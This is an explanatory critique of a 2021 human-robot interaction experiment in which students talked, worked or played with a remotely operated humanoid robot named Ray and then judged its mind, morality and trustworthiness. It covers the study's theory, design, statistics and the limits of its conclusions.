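# "Forms and Frames": an experiment on how the kind of interaction affects judgments of a robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness

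## The question and the theory behind the study

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people perceive, use and respond to robots. One question in the field is whether people judge the same robot differently depending on what they do with it. Banks, Koban and Chauveau (2021) tested this in *Forms and Frames* with 117 students, who talked, worked or played with a humanoid robot for five minutes and then judged its mind, morality and trustworthiness. The assigned activity made no detectable difference to judgments of mind or morality and a small difference to trust. Some kinds of trust were more strongly related to what the students thought they had been doing than to the activity they were assigned. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work.

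A social robot is a machine with a body that imitates social behavior suited to its setting. Most people have little experience with social robots and tend to fall back on habits from dealing with other people. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2023) describes earlier research by Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar in which people tended to think of a machine as a companion during meaningful social interaction and as a tool when they were simply using it. If this holds generally, an experimenter who only has people solve puzzles with a robot will get a one-sided picture of what they think robots are.

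### Three forms of interaction

Banks and colleagues sort interactions into three broad forms: social, task and play. Almost any interaction is social in some sense, so they use the word only for interactions whose main purpose is company. In a task interaction, people exert mental or physical effort mainly to serve their own interest (a runner training for a marathon with an AI coach), another person's (an electrician working for a homeowner) or an employer's. Play is harder to distinguish from sociable talk because both are ends in themselves. Play differs in that it is separate from everyday work and social life and has a system of pretend rules that the players apply to the situation. Games are the obvious example, but teasing and general silliness also count.

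Real interactions seldom fit one form neatly. The theory allows for this through prototypicality, which is how good an example of its category something is. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, illustrate this with the everyday concept of a dog. The word calls up a barking animal with fur and a tail, and some dogs are closer to that picture than others. The picture is not a definition, because hairless Chihuahuas are also dogs, as are basenjis, which do not bark.

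Interactions vary in the same way. A "professional" interaction may be formal, hierarchical or set in a workplace, but it can lack one of these features and still be professional. Banks and colleagues put prototypicality on a scale from 0 (not an example of the form at all) to 1 (a perfect example). A robot and a person playing soccer in a park are a good example of play. If they played in a grocery store, they would still be playing, but the example would be poorer because the setting is wrong. Banks and colleagues give no rule for calculating where either case falls on the scale, so the numbers are a way to think about interactions rather than measure them.

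The features that define a form fall into six clusters, most of which come from a formula by the political scientist Harold Lasswell. In *The structure and function of communication in society* (1948), he proposed describing an act of communication by answering five questions: who, says what, in which channel, to whom, with what effect. Banks and colleagues merge "who" and "to whom" into agents, the kinds of beings that take part. "What" becomes content. "Channel" becomes structure, which covers how people compose their messages and how the exchange unfolds. "Effect" becomes outcomes, which covers both people's goals and the results. They add context (the physical and social surroundings) and norms (the rules for acceptable behavior), reasoning that all communication happens inside some social situation.

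Drawing on earlier research about human communication, they describe the typical features of each form as follows.

| Cluster | Social | Task | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | People of roughly equal power | People with complementary skills and authority | People who know each other and share a reason for playing |
| Content | Life stories, opinions | Goals and how to reach them | The activity itself; jokes and teasing |
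| Structure | Turn-taking, growing self-disclosure | Standard procedures, efficient channels, timelines | Frameworks for competing, collaborating or creating |
| Outcomes | Closeness, familiarity | Achieving the aim, feeling competent, rewards | Pleasure, sometimes meaning |
| Context | Personal spaces or informal gathering places, in leisure time | Workspaces, often with a hierarchy | Private spaces or public places meant for play |
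| Norms | Manners, attention to the other person | Shared or tiered responsibility, division of roles | Keeping to the rules, or freedom from the usual ones; suspending disbelief |

Banks and colleagues call this typology tentative. They built their experiment on its three forms and did not set out to test whether people would sort interactions into these groups on their own.

### Why a familiar form might change what people expect

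The study draws on three ideas from psychology and sociology to explain how the form of an interaction could affect judgments about a robot. The first is the schema, which is general knowledge that a person has distilled from many experiences. Schemas strongly influence how people perceive, interpret and remember events, according to *Neurobiology of Schemas and Schema-Mediated Memory* (Gilboa and Marlatte, 2017). Someone who has sat through many job interviews, for example, has a schema for them and brings it to the next one.

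A script is a simple kind of schema. *Psychological status of the script concept* (Abelson, 1981) defines it as knowledge of a stock sequence of events. The standard example is a meal in a restaurant. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) point out that someone who reads a brief text about John's visit to a restaurant can use the script to answer whether he ate and whether he got a bill, even if the text mentions neither.

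A frame is a person's interpretation of a particular situation, which affects which of its features matter to them. The idea comes largely from the sociologist Erving Goffman. In a companion study, *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, Banks and Koban (2021) distinguish frames that people hold from frames that somebody produces for them. For example, when the internet was new, some newsmagazines covered it in their politics or finance sections and others under science or media, each presenting it to readers as a different sort of thing. Readers could accept such a frame or resist it in favor of their own. Similarly, a student in a laboratory can privately decide that a task is a chore even if the experimenter calls it a game.

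According to the theory, a student who sits down opposite a robot might hear that they will play a game together. The student recognizes the situation as play because the instructions and turn-taking resemble those of other games. The script for play then leads the student to expect that the robot, like any partner in a game, will take turns, keep to the rules and perhaps joke. The student notices whatever bears on these expectations and judges the robot by them.

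The theory is plausible, but its last step is a big one, from expecting a robot to take its turn in a game to believing that it has a mind. Banks and colleagues knew this step might fail. They note that people already apply familiar scripts to robots and infer robots' mental states much as they infer those of humans, but that nobody knew whether the form of the interaction affects either process.

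### What counts as judging a robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness

Mind perception means crediting another agent with mental capacities. An influential 2007 survey, which Gray and colleagues summarize, found two dimensions: experience (the capacity to feel hunger, fear or pleasure) and agency (the capacity to plan, remember and control oneself). Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, suspected that agency combined too many different capacities. He had students rate agents such as a human adult, a rabbit and a robot on 28 capacities, then repeated the ratings with other lists of capacities and other participants. Experience stayed largely the same, but agency split into two dimensions.

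The result is the three capacities that Banks and colleagues measured. Reality-interaction capacity is the ability to deal with the world by perceiving, learning, communicating and moving around. Affective capacity is the ability to feel. Social-moral capacity is the ability to understand other minds and to tell right from wrong. Participants rated the robot on 20 specific abilities, such as "feeling happy".

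They also answered yes or no to whether the robot has a mind, a judgment called mind ascription. This answer can differ from what the ratings suggest. A person may grant that a robot perceives, remembers and plans but still deny that it has a mind because it was made in a factory or lacks a soul. Koban and Banks later pooled six studies of the same robot, with 967 participants, and found that the two kinds of judgment overlap only partly. People who credited the robot with more feeling were more likely to say it had a mind. Ratings of its social and moral understanding were not significantly related to the answer.

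Banks and colleagues asked about both moral capacity and moral character. Moral capacity is the ability to make moral judgments. They measured it with part of a questionnaire that covers morality and dependence on programming or human control, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024). Moral character is how caring, fair, loyal, respectful of authority and pure the robot would be as a moral actor. They then asked, as a yes-or-no question, whether the robot "can be moral or immoral".

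All of these concern moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, rather than moral patiency, the capacity to be wronged and so to deserve moral concern. Gray and colleagues give examples of the difference. People protect a puppy from harm but do not blame it for injustice, so it is a moral patient but not a moral agent. They hold a corporation responsible for what it does but grant it few rights. An adult human is usually both.

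The article's vocabulary makes this distinction easy to miss. Banks and colleagues call their yes-or-no question a measure of "moral status", but it asked only about agency. Philosophers often use that phrase for whether a being's interests count, and Banks's own later definition, in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* (2024), includes patiency as well as agency. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024) reproduces a questionnaire that Banks and Nicholas Bowman published two years after the experiment, which has people agree or disagree that a robot "should be treated as an equal" or should have its opinions considered. Banks and colleagues did not ask the students anything like this, so the study does not show whether people think robots deserve moral concern, or whether a conversation or a game would change their minds.

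We also can't infer the answer from the other measures. Ratings of affective capacity come closest, since people in the 2007 survey who saw more experience in a being also tended to grant it more rights. But that correlation is across very different beings, from babies to God, and rating whether a robot can feel is different from judging how to treat it. Judgments of moral agency help even less. According to one theory, the more people see someone as a moral agent, the less they see them as a moral patient. Banks reports that some evidence on robots fits this theory, while other evidence shows agency and patiency rising together.

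In this research, trust is the feeling that one can rely on a robot not to exploit one's vulnerability. Trustworthiness is a judgment about the robot itself, which the *MDMT*, a questionnaire by Ullman and Malle (2019), divides into capacity trustworthiness (how capable and reliable the robot seems) and moral trustworthiness (how sincere and ethical it seems). A person might rely on a robot to find shapes in a photograph and have no opinion about its sincerity. Banks and colleagues measured both parts and asked participants directly whether they trusted the robot (explicit trust). They also asked how close participants would be willing to get to it physically, in relationship and in conversation (social distance), and whether they would meet it again to chat, work on a difficult problem or play a game.

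### The predictions

Banks and colleagues made five predictions, all of them about the assigned activity. Three concern mind perception, with one capacity for each form:

- Social interaction should lead to the highest ratings of affective capacity. People who talk for the sake of talking disclose things about themselves, and disclosure breeds intimacy, so a conversation should bring out whatever feeling the robot appears to have.
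- Task interaction should lead to the highest ratings of reality-interaction capacity. Partners in a task share responsibility and make step-by-step progress toward a goal, which puts the robot's ability to perceive and act on display.
- Play should lead to the highest ratings of social-moral capacity, because players are supposed to play fair and to coordinate with each other.

The other two predictions concern trustworthiness. Banks and colleagues expected social interaction and play to produce more moral trustworthiness than a task would. They reasoned that social interaction rests on authentic self-disclosure and leads to closeness, while play rests on rules and fairness. They expected task and play to produce more capacity trustworthiness than social interaction. People come to trust an agent's abilities after seeing some competence, and partly by making decisions with it, and both tasks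 and games let them do these things.

The reasoning about play is the weakest of these. Fairness is a norm of games, but so is permitted deceit. Banks and colleagues themselves suggest that a robot's lie might offend in a conversation but be welcome as a poker face. A cooperative game with a well-behaved partner also gives a player little chance to learn whether that partner would cheat.

Banks and colleagues asked open questions where earlier research pointed in no clear direction. They did not predict whether the activity would affect explicit trust, social distance, willingness to meet the robot again, or yes-or-no answers about whether it had a mind. They also made no prediction about moral evaluation. The norms of a given form of interaction might make people readier to acknowledge a robot as a moral actor. But moral judgments depend heavily on what an agent says and does, and the robot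 in this experiment would talk about, search for or steer triangles. The researchers chose triangles because they are morally neutral, and acknowledged before reporting any results that this neutrality could keep moral judgments from varying at all.

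## How the experiment was run

Banks and colleagues invited students to a study on "interacting with robots in different situations" and offered course credit and five dollars. They excluded three people because of technical problems, impaired vision and missing survey answers, which left 117. The average age was 20.4, 74 were women and 43 were men, and about two thirds were white. The researchers randomly assigned 40 students to talk with the robot, 38 to work on a task with it and 39 to play a game with it. Each student did only one activity, so every comparison is between different people.

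### A participant's visit

Before coming to the laboratory, each student filled in an online survey about their experience with robots, their attitudes to robots and new technology, and personal details such as age. Once there, the student gave consent and followed the experimenter into a second room to meet a humanoid robot called Ray. Ray was a RoboThespian 4, made by the British company Engineered Arts, with a white, lighted body, a humanlike female face and an American woman's voice. The researchers called the robot "she" to keep participants from each choosing a gender for it, according to Koban and Banks.

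The experimenter then left the room briefly so that the student and Ray could get acquainted. Ray asked about the student's major, current studies and hobbies, and said its own pastime was "reading the news on the internet". This chat was meant to let some of the novelty of a talking robot wear off. The experimenter came back, explained the assigned activity and left again. Five minutes later, the experimenter returned and led the student back to the first room, where the student completed the final survey out of sight of the robot and the experimenter.

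### The hidden operator

One of three student assistants operated Ray from another room by choosing from 36 prepared scripts of speech and movement. This method, in which a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe is autonomous, is called Wizard of Oz. Some scripts were all-purpose replies, such as "Oh, very good", "No, I don't think so" and "Interesting", and others were for a particular activity. The assistants trained for six hours and practiced with people who did not know how the robot worked.

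Participants heard that Ray could sense its environment, listen and respond in conversation. The cover story for its limits was that Ray was still "learning how to speak to humans well", so they should not be surprised by an imperfect answer. Banks and colleagues do not report asking whether anyone suspected an operator.

Fixed scripts keep a robot's behavior similar from one participant to the next, but they probably did not suit all three activities equally well. A vague reply like "Interesting" is passable when someone is steering a triangle around an obstacle, but it is more noticeable in a conversation, where there is little else to attend to. If students judged Ray less favorably after talking with it, one reason could be that the robot was worse at conversation than at puzzles.

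### Three activities about triangles

In the social condition, the student and the robot had a "friendly conversation" about triangular things in everyday life. Ray asked the student to name some, to think of a favorite triangle, to explain an unfamiliar one and to speculate about why triangles matter. Both typed the topics they discussed into a Word document on a wall-mounted screen. The typing gave Ray something visible to do, as it had in the other two activities.

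In the task condition, participants searched photographs for hidden triangles, a task similar to the picture tests websites use to check that visitors are human. A moving cursor showed Ray's choices on the screen. Ray made suggestions, described its actions and asked for help.

In the play condition, participants played *DeRu*, a puzzle game in which two players cooperate to guide triangles past obstacles to their goals. Ray controlled a game piece, suggested moves and commented on its own. The instructions explained the rules and emphasized taking turns and having fun.

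Banks and colleagues tried to vary only two of the theory's six groups of features, outcomes and norms, and to keep the other four the same.

| | Social | Task | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Talking about triangular things | Finding triangles in photographs | Guiding triangles through a puzzle game |
| Stated aim | "get to know each other" | "accuracy in identifying triangles" | "having fun" |
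| Stated norms | Socialize, share experiences | Complete a task together, be accurate, follow specific instructions | Play together, beat levels, meet challenges |
| Held constant: agents | A student and Ray | Same | Same |
| Held constant: content | Triangles | Same | Same |
| Held constant: structure | Speech, turn-taking, self-disclosure, actions shown on a screen, rising difficulty | Same | Same |
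| Held constant: context | A bare laboratory, seated across a table from Ray, for research | Same | Same |

Without these controls, if one group had chatted about childhood in a café while another sorted parts in a workshop, nobody could tell whether the topic, the place or the purpose had changed their judgments. But the features that the researchers held constant also help make a conversation feel like a conversation or a game feel like a game. People reveal less about themselves by discussing a favorite triangle than by telling their life story. A laboratory session can also feel like work whatever the instructions say, because the student has come to complete a study.

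The getting-acquainted chat made the three conditions even more alike. Every student, including those who then searched photographs or played *DeRu*, had first talked with Ray about studies and hobbies. Banks and colleagues predicted that conversation would make Ray seem more capable of feeling because it involves self-disclosure, but every student had already disclosed something in the chat. The task and the game were also similar, since both involved cooperating on a visual puzzle and making step-by-step progress toward a goal. The experiment therefore compared three fairly similar encounters with different stated purposes. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that their controls may have removed features that influence social judgments, and suggest that future studies use much clearer examples of each form.

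### What the final survey asked

Most questions used seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the answers to related questions. Of the 20 questions about Ray's mental capacities, four were about reality-interaction capacity (such as "moving on their own"), eight about affective capacity and eight about social-moral capacity (such as "telling right from wrong").

Students judged Ray's moral capacity by answering six questions from Banks's perceived moral agency scale. They also rated Ray's moral character, using a questionnaire developed for characters in the media. Parts of the questionnaire suited a robot poorly, so the researchers worked with one of the questionnaire's developers to replace a purity question about smoking with one about a computer virus. They later dropped questions about a "healthy lifestyle" and "loyalty to friends" because the answers correlated poorly with answers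 to the other questions in their sets.

The researchers also discarded an entire measure, the moral agency scale's four questions about dependence on programming or human control. Its reliability, meaning how consistently people answer questions meant to measure the same thing, was only .53, where 1 is perfect and .70 is a common minimum. This left the study with ratings of whether Ray could make moral judgments but none of whether Ray acted independently, the other half of moral agency as the scale defines it. The remaining measures' reliabilities ranged from .69 for purity to .91 for moral trustworthiness.

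The trust questionnaire by Ullman and Malle consists of 16 words or short phrases. Eight concern capacity trustworthiness, including "reliable", "predictable" and "competent", and eight concern moral trustworthiness, including "sincere", "principled" and "has integrity". Its instructions recommend a "Does Not Fit" option for every item, so that people don't have to rate a simple machine on qualities such as candor. Banks and colleagues do not mention whether their students had this option. If they did not, a middling score for moral trustworthiness could mean either that students trusted the robot moderately or that they thought the question made no sense.

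The researchers measured social distance with a scale that Banks and Edwards introduced in *A common social distance scale for robots and humans*. Banks and Edwards developed it because earlier studies had relied on substitutes such as physical proximity. The scale has one question each for physical, relational and conversational distance. Each question offers steps of increasing closeness, and a person who accepts one step should also accept all the less close ones. Scores run from 0 to 6, and higher scores mean more closeness. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, measured the same three dimensions with statements such as "I would stand next to the robot", "I would accept the robot as a buddy" and "I would share a deep secret with the robot".

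In a single question, students said whether the interaction was most like "having a conversation", "completing a task" or "playing a game". The researchers included it as a check on the experiment, because they suspected that anything done in a laboratory might feel like a task. The question is a crude measure for a theory in which prototypicality comes in degrees, because students could choose only one answer. A student who found *DeRu* slightly more like a task than a game gave the same answer as one who found it purely a task. Students also described the experience in their own words in response to an open question, "What was it like to spend time with Ray as you did?"

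### Missing answers and adjusted averages

An error in the survey meant that the first 44 participants saw only two of the three sets of questions on mind, morality and trust. The error was unrelated to what students thought of Ray, so it probably did not favor one activity over another, but it made the sample smaller. The published statistics imply 106 complete cases for each set, though all 117 students answered the questions about social distance and meeting Ray again. That leaves 11 missing cases in each of the three sets, or 33 in total, but there should be 44 if 44 people each missed one set. The article refers readers to an online supplement for the details.

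For yes-or-no answers, the researchers used chi-square tests, which compare the proportions in each group. For ratings, they compared group averages after adjusting for other characteristics that might affect the answers (covariates). They first tested related ratings together, such as the three mental capacities, and then each rating separately. They ran the whole analysis twice, grouping participants first by the activity they were assigned and then by the activity they perceived.

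Adjusting for some of the covariates is unproblematic. Students reported their attitudes to robots and technology before they met Ray, so the activity could not have affected their answers. The adjustment removes some of the variation between people and makes a real effect easier to see.

However, the researchers also adjusted for how humanlike and how likeable students found Ray. The article lists these impressions as part of the final survey, so students apparently rated Ray after the activity, which may have affected their ratings. Suppose that a game makes Ray more likeable, and that students who like Ray more also consider it more sincere. Part of the game's effect on moral trustworthiness then comes from making Ray more likeable. Comparing only students who like Ray equally removes that part and makes the game's effect look smaller than it was. The adjustment can also create a misleading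 difference if something else, such as a student's mood, affects both likeability and trust.

A survey of 758 people about chatbots suggests that the concern is realistic. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used questions from the same family as those about Ray. People who found a chatbot more humanlike tended to credit it with more agency, and people who found it more likeable tended to consider it more capable of morality. The survey cannot show which impression came first, and chatbots are not robots. Still, it found that the impressions Banks and colleagues adjusted for are related to the kind of judgment they wanted to explain. Their chi-square tests avoid this problem because they include no covariates.

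### The rule for borderline results

A p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the activity had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below .05. Banks and colleagues also decided to interpret results with p between .051 and .100 if the effect was at least moderate, arguing that small samples unfairly raise p values. They counted an effect as moderate if Cramér's V was at least .21 for yes-or-no answers or partial eta squared was at least .06 for ratings. Cramér's V runs from 0 (no relationship between activity and answer) to 1 (a perfect one). Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in a rating that is associated with the activity, after excluding the variation explained by the covariates.

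The rule adds less information than it seems to, because the effect size determines the p value for a given number of participants. With 106 people in three groups, a V of .21 corresponds to a p value of about .097, so nearly every yes-or-no comparison with p below .10 passes. In effect, the rule raises the usual threshold from .05 to almost .10. It changes nothing for ratings, because a partial eta squared of .06 already gives a p value just under .05. The .21 cutoff is also low, because it conventionally marks a moderate effect in tables with at least three rows and three columns. For three groups answering yes or no, the conventional cutoff is .30.

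### How large an effect the study could detect

The article reports no calculation of how large an effect the experiment could reliably detect, but the sample size allows a rough estimate. With 106 usable cases in three groups, a true effect would need a V of about .30 or a partial eta squared of about .085 for the experiment to have 80% power. This is a common standard, and it means that four out of five such experiments would produce a significant result.

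These are sizable differences. A V of .30 would arise if about 68% of one group said that Ray had a mind, 50% of another and 32% of the third. With a partial eta squared of .085, the highest and lowest group averages would be about three quarters of a standard deviation apart if the third group were halfway between them. For the ratings of Ray's mental capacities, that is roughly one point on the seven-point scale, or somewhat less after the adjustments. The experiment could easily miss smaller differences. If the true partial eta squared were .06, which the researchers count as a moderate effect, they would have had only about a 60% chance of a significant result.

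Other researchers do such a calculation in advance to choose their sample size. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) calculated that they needed 210 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and recruited 254 for their first experiment. However, they used an online questionnaire, which takes much less work than seating students one at a time across from a robot with a hidden operator.

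## What the results show and how far they can be trusted

### Results by assigned activity

Talking, working or playing with Ray made no detectable difference to what students thought about its mind. Banks and colleagues had predicted that each activity would lead students to see a different mental capacity in Ray, but the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the three capacities (p = .837) or in whether they said that Ray had a mind (p = .215).

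Koban and Banks later published the averages across all the students. On the seven-point scale, Ray received 4.80 for reality-interaction capacity, 3.73 for social-moral capacity and 2.55 for affective capacity. Most students evidently doubted that Ray could feel much, and talking with it did not make them detectably more willing to believe that it could. Even so, 50 of 106 said that it had a mind.

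Moral judgments did not differ significantly between activities either, whether students rated Ray's moral character (p = .161), rated its moral capacity (p = .279) or answered yes or no to whether it could be moral or immoral (p = .860). Banks and colleagues suggest that triangles may not have been meaningful enough to affect such judgments. Students did disagree about Ray, with a standard deviation of 1.51 points in ratings of its social-moral capacity. None of the three activities gave Ray a chance to do anything right or wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about activities that would.

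Because so few students took part, a non-significant result is also weak evidence that there was no effect. For the question of whether Ray had a mind, Cramér's V was .171. If that were the true size of the effect, only about one in three experiments like this one would detect it.

The assigned activity may have affected trust. When asked directly, 71.43% of the task group said they trusted Ray, compared with 57.58% of the play group and 44.74% of the social group. The article gives no counts, but only 25 of 35, 19 of 33 and 17 of 38 match both the percentages and the total of 106.

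Of the 106 students, 61 (57.5%) trusted Ray. If the activity made no difference, each group's rate should be close to that, which gives the expected numbers below. For every yes and no cell, the test squares the gap between the actual and expected numbers and divides it by the expected number. The task group's 25 yeses contribute (25 − 20.14)² / 20.14 = 1.17, and its 10 noes contribute (10 − 14.86)² / 14.86 = 1.59.

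| Assigned activity | Yes | Expected yes | No | Expected no | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 25 | 20.14 | 10 | 14.86 | 2.76 |
| Play | 19 | 18.99 | 14 | 14.01 | 0.00 |
| Social | 17 | 21.87 | 21 | 16.13 | 2.55 |

The contributions add up to 5.31, which matches the figure in the article. With three groups and two possible answers, this gives p = .070. Dividing 5.31 by 106 and taking the square root gives a V of .224.

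The whole result comes from about five more yeses than expected after the task and about five fewer after the conversation. The gap between those two groups is 27 percentage points, but with so few students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 48 points. Comparing only these two groups would give a p value of about .02, but they are the most different of the three possible pairs, and correcting for that choice raises it back to about .06.

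The trust questionnaire results were similarly borderline. The two kinds of trustworthiness differed significantly between the groups when analyzed together (p = .010), but not when analyzed separately (p = .058 for moral trustworthiness and .064 for capacity trustworthiness). Their partial eta squared values, .057 and .054, also fell just short of the researchers' benchmark of .06, so Banks and colleagues concluded that the data did not support their predictions about trust. They did interpret the yes-or-no answers, because the V of .224 exceeded the benchmark of .21, although this result had a higher p value than either separate trust result. They cite *The Importance of Effect Size Reporting in Communication Research Reports* (Bowman, 2017) for their effect-size rule.

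The clearest difference was in physical closeness. On a scale from 0 to 6, students were more comfortable being near Ray after the task (4.16) or the game (4.08) than after the conversation (3.40; p = .010). Their answers also varied more after the conversation (standard deviation 1.65) than after the task (0.92), so some students apparently wanted to stay well away from Ray while others did not mind being near it. The activity did not significantly affect how close students were willing to get to Ray in relationship or in conversation.

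Students who had played or done the task were also more willing to come back and play a game (5.79 and 5.55 out of 7) than those who had talked (4.85; p = .026). This evidence is weaker than the p value suggests, because the joint test of the three questions about meeting Ray again was not significant (p = .061). Researchers test related questions together first to avoid picking out a chance result.

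Banks and colleagues attribute these results to what people expect of robots. People tend to think of a robot as a machine that works efficiently and without bias, so a task lets the robot do what they think robots are for. A conversation or a game may lead them to expect social skills that Ray did not have, and then disappoint them.

This explanation fits the task and social groups better than the play group. If the game also led to disappointment, students who played should have reacted like those who talked with Ray, but they were about as comfortable near Ray as the task group and the most willing to play again. A simpler possibility is that Ray's stock replies worked worst in the conversation. Velentza, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *What Robots Do Matters More Than What They Look Like*, found that 81 people watching videos trusted robots most when the robots gave instructions and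 least when they asked for personal information. That fits the idea that tasks suit robots, but the viewers may also have been protecting their privacy.

### Results by perceived activity

When students said what the session had been most like, 66 of the 117 chose completing a task, 31 playing a game and 20 having a conversation. At least half of the 40 students in the social group therefore chose something other than a conversation. Banks and colleagues report that a task was the most common answer in all three groups. This means at most 19 of the 39 students who played *DeRu* can have called it a game, so at least 12 of the 31 "game" answers came from students who had talked about triangles or searched for them in photographs.

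This supports the researchers' concern that the activities were too alike and that the laboratory made everything feel like a task, but it does not invalidate the comparison by assigned activity. *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* (O'Keefe, 2003) gives the example of comparing a long message with a short one. The messages differ in length even if readers do not notice. Similarly, the students assigned to *DeRu* played it, regardless of what they called it afterwards.

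O'Keefe recommends treating such perceptions as a possible step between what the experimenter changes and the outcome. The researcher would test whether the activity affected the perception, whether the perception was related to the judgment, and whether the perception explained any effect of the activity. Banks and colleagues instead repeated their analysis with perceived activity in place of assigned activity, and got quite different results.

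| Judgment | By assigned activity | By perceived activity |
|---|---|---|
| Mental capacities | p = .837 | p = .126 |
| Mind ascription | p = .215 | p = .074 |
| Moral character | p = .161 | p = .067 |
| Moral capacity | p = .279 | p = .295 |
| Can be moral or immoral | p = .860 | p = .122 |
| Moral trustworthiness | p = .058 | p < .001 |
| Capacity trustworthiness | p = .064 | No significant difference reported |
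| Explicit trust | p = .070 | p = .988 |
| Social distance (joint test) | p = .033 | p = .362 |
| Willingness to play again | p = .026 | p < .001 |

The largest difference was in moral trustworthiness. Students who thought the interaction was a conversation gave Ray an average of 5.08 out of 7, compared with 4.50 for those who thought it was a game and 4.02 for those who thought it was a task. Partial eta squared was .171, about three times the value for assigned activity. Banks and colleagues had predicted that social interaction and play would make Ray seem more morally trustworthy than a task would, and they count this result as partial support. But explicit trust, which had seemed to depend on the assigned activity, was almost identical in the three perceived groups.

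Answers about Ray's mind showed a similar split, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share who said that Ray had a mind was 60.00% among those who perceived a conversation, 59.26% among those who perceived a game and 37.29% among those who perceived a task. Willingness to play again was 6.42 among students who perceived a game and about 5 in the other two groups.

These results make it harder to believe that a task increases trust by matching people's expectations of robots. That explanation presumably requires people to see the activity as a task, but the students who did were no more likely than the others to say they trusted Ray, and they thought it less sincere and ethical than the others did.

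### Why the second analysis cannot show cause

Random assignment makes groups alike on average before the experiment begins, so any later difference between them comes from either chance or what the experimenter did. But students decided for themselves whether they saw the session as a conversation, and reported this after five minutes with Ray, so that view was not randomly assigned.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate the danger with a class meant to increase voting. Suppose researchers randomly assign some students to the class and later compare only those with little interest in politics. Students who are still uninterested after taking the class are probably unusually apathetic, so they may vote less than uninterested students who never took it. The class can then appear to reduce voting even if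 it does not. The resulting error can be of any size and in either direction. Montgomery and colleagues found this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals. Those studies grouped participants by, or adjusted for, something the experiment could have affected.

Similarly, the students who called their session a conversation may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their judgments. Perhaps they were more sociable, or Ray's stock replies happened to suit what they said. They may also have rated Ray as sincere and called the session a conversation because they liked Ray.

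Some evidence suggests that a good impression of this robot spreads from one judgment to another. In an online experiment, Banks told 422 people that Ray either had or lacked a certain quality, such as a mind or trustworthiness, and then showed them a video of the robot. Positive statements led to higher ratings of mind, morality and trustworthiness overall, whichever quality they mentioned. The link between these judgments was less stable when people met the robot in person, as the students in the 2021 experiment did.

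But liking is probably not the whole explanation. Banks and colleagues adjusted the trustworthiness ratings for how likeable students found Ray, which should remove at least part of the influence of liking. A generally good impression should also have increased explicit trust, but explicit trust did not differ.

More specifically, the cause could be reversed if students' views of Ray affected what they called the exchange. A conversation normally requires a partner who means what it says. A student who thinks Ray is sincere or has a mind may therefore be more willing to call the exchange a conversation, while one who sees only a machine producing sentences may call it a task. This would explain the differences in moral trustworthiness and mind ascription without implying a difference in explicit trust.

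Banks and colleagues prefer the opposite explanation, that seeing an interaction as social increases moral trust because both sides disclose something about themselves. If disclosure were responsible, though, assignment to the conversation should also have had a clear effect, but differences by assigned activity were not significant. Koban and Banks were more cautious when they reused the data. They declined to say whether seeing feeling in Ray led students to say it had a mind or the other way round, because students reported both after meeting the robot.

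A better test would give everyone the same activity and randomly vary whether the experimenter calls it a task or a game. Some people might still reject the label, as *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* suggests, but the groups would at least be alike at the start.

### Play and the mentions of time

Banks and colleagues found three themes in the students' answers to the open question about the experience: their feelings (150 mentions), what Ray could or could not do (147) and time (125). The time theme included what students expected beforehand, how their feelings changed during the session ("at first, I felt scared") and references to minutes or to wanting more time.

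Two people coded a tenth of the answers to check that they agreed on which themes were present. They agreed well on feelings and time. For Ray's abilities, they gave the same code to 83.3% of the answers, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was −.045, slightly worse than chance. Banks and colleagues accepted this because the code was rare in the sample. One coder then coded the rest.

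None of the themes differed significantly by assigned activity. Only time differed significantly by perceived activity (p = .003). Students who saw the activity as a game were more likely to mention time than those who saw it as a task. Banks and colleagues infer that play may ease people into accepting robots. A game might turn the robot from an outsider into a teammate, or create a "magic circle", a space apart from ordinary life in which it no longer matters that the other player is a machine. People might notice only afterwards that their attitude had changed.

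The mentions of time are weak evidence for this. The coders did not distinguish remarks that feelings had changed from factual ones such as "we spent time together". The question contained the words "spend time with Ray", so some students may just have repeated its wording. The idea of a teammate is not specific to play, because students also cooperated with Ray in the photograph task.

Students who saw the interaction as a game were significantly more willing to play with Ray again, but not to chat or work on a difficult problem with it. This could simply mean that they enjoy games, rather than that play makes people accept robots more generally. Students assigned to the game were barely more willing to play again than those assigned to the task. Banks and colleagues speculate that the best way to build trust may be a task that feels social or playful, but they did not test any such combination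 of assigned and perceived activity.

### The number of tests

The more tests researchers run, the more likely it is that at least one will be significant by chance. Banks and colleagues compared the groups on nine sets of judgments and three themes, once by assigned activity and once by perceived activity. Counting related ratings as one test, that makes 24 tests before any follow-up on individual ratings. If nothing had any effect, on average about one of the 24 would still have a p value below .05. The article reports no correction for the number of tests.

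A strict correction for nine tests would lower the significance threshold from .05 to about .0056, and none of the differences by assigned activity would remain significant. Two differences by perceived activity would, those in trustworthiness (p < .001) and willingness to meet Ray again (p = .004). The correction is probably too strict, because the judgments are related and so the tests are not independent. Even so, the randomized comparison produced only tentative results, and the statistically strongest ones come from the analysis by perceived activity, which cannot establish cause. Banks and colleagues say that the missing answers make a replication necessary.

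### How the abstract differs from the results

In the abstract, Banks and colleagues say that the type of interaction somewhat influenced trust but not judgments of mind or morality. This is a fair summary if "not" means that they detected no effect. They also say that students' perceptions of the interaction were "more impactful", which treats an association as an influence.

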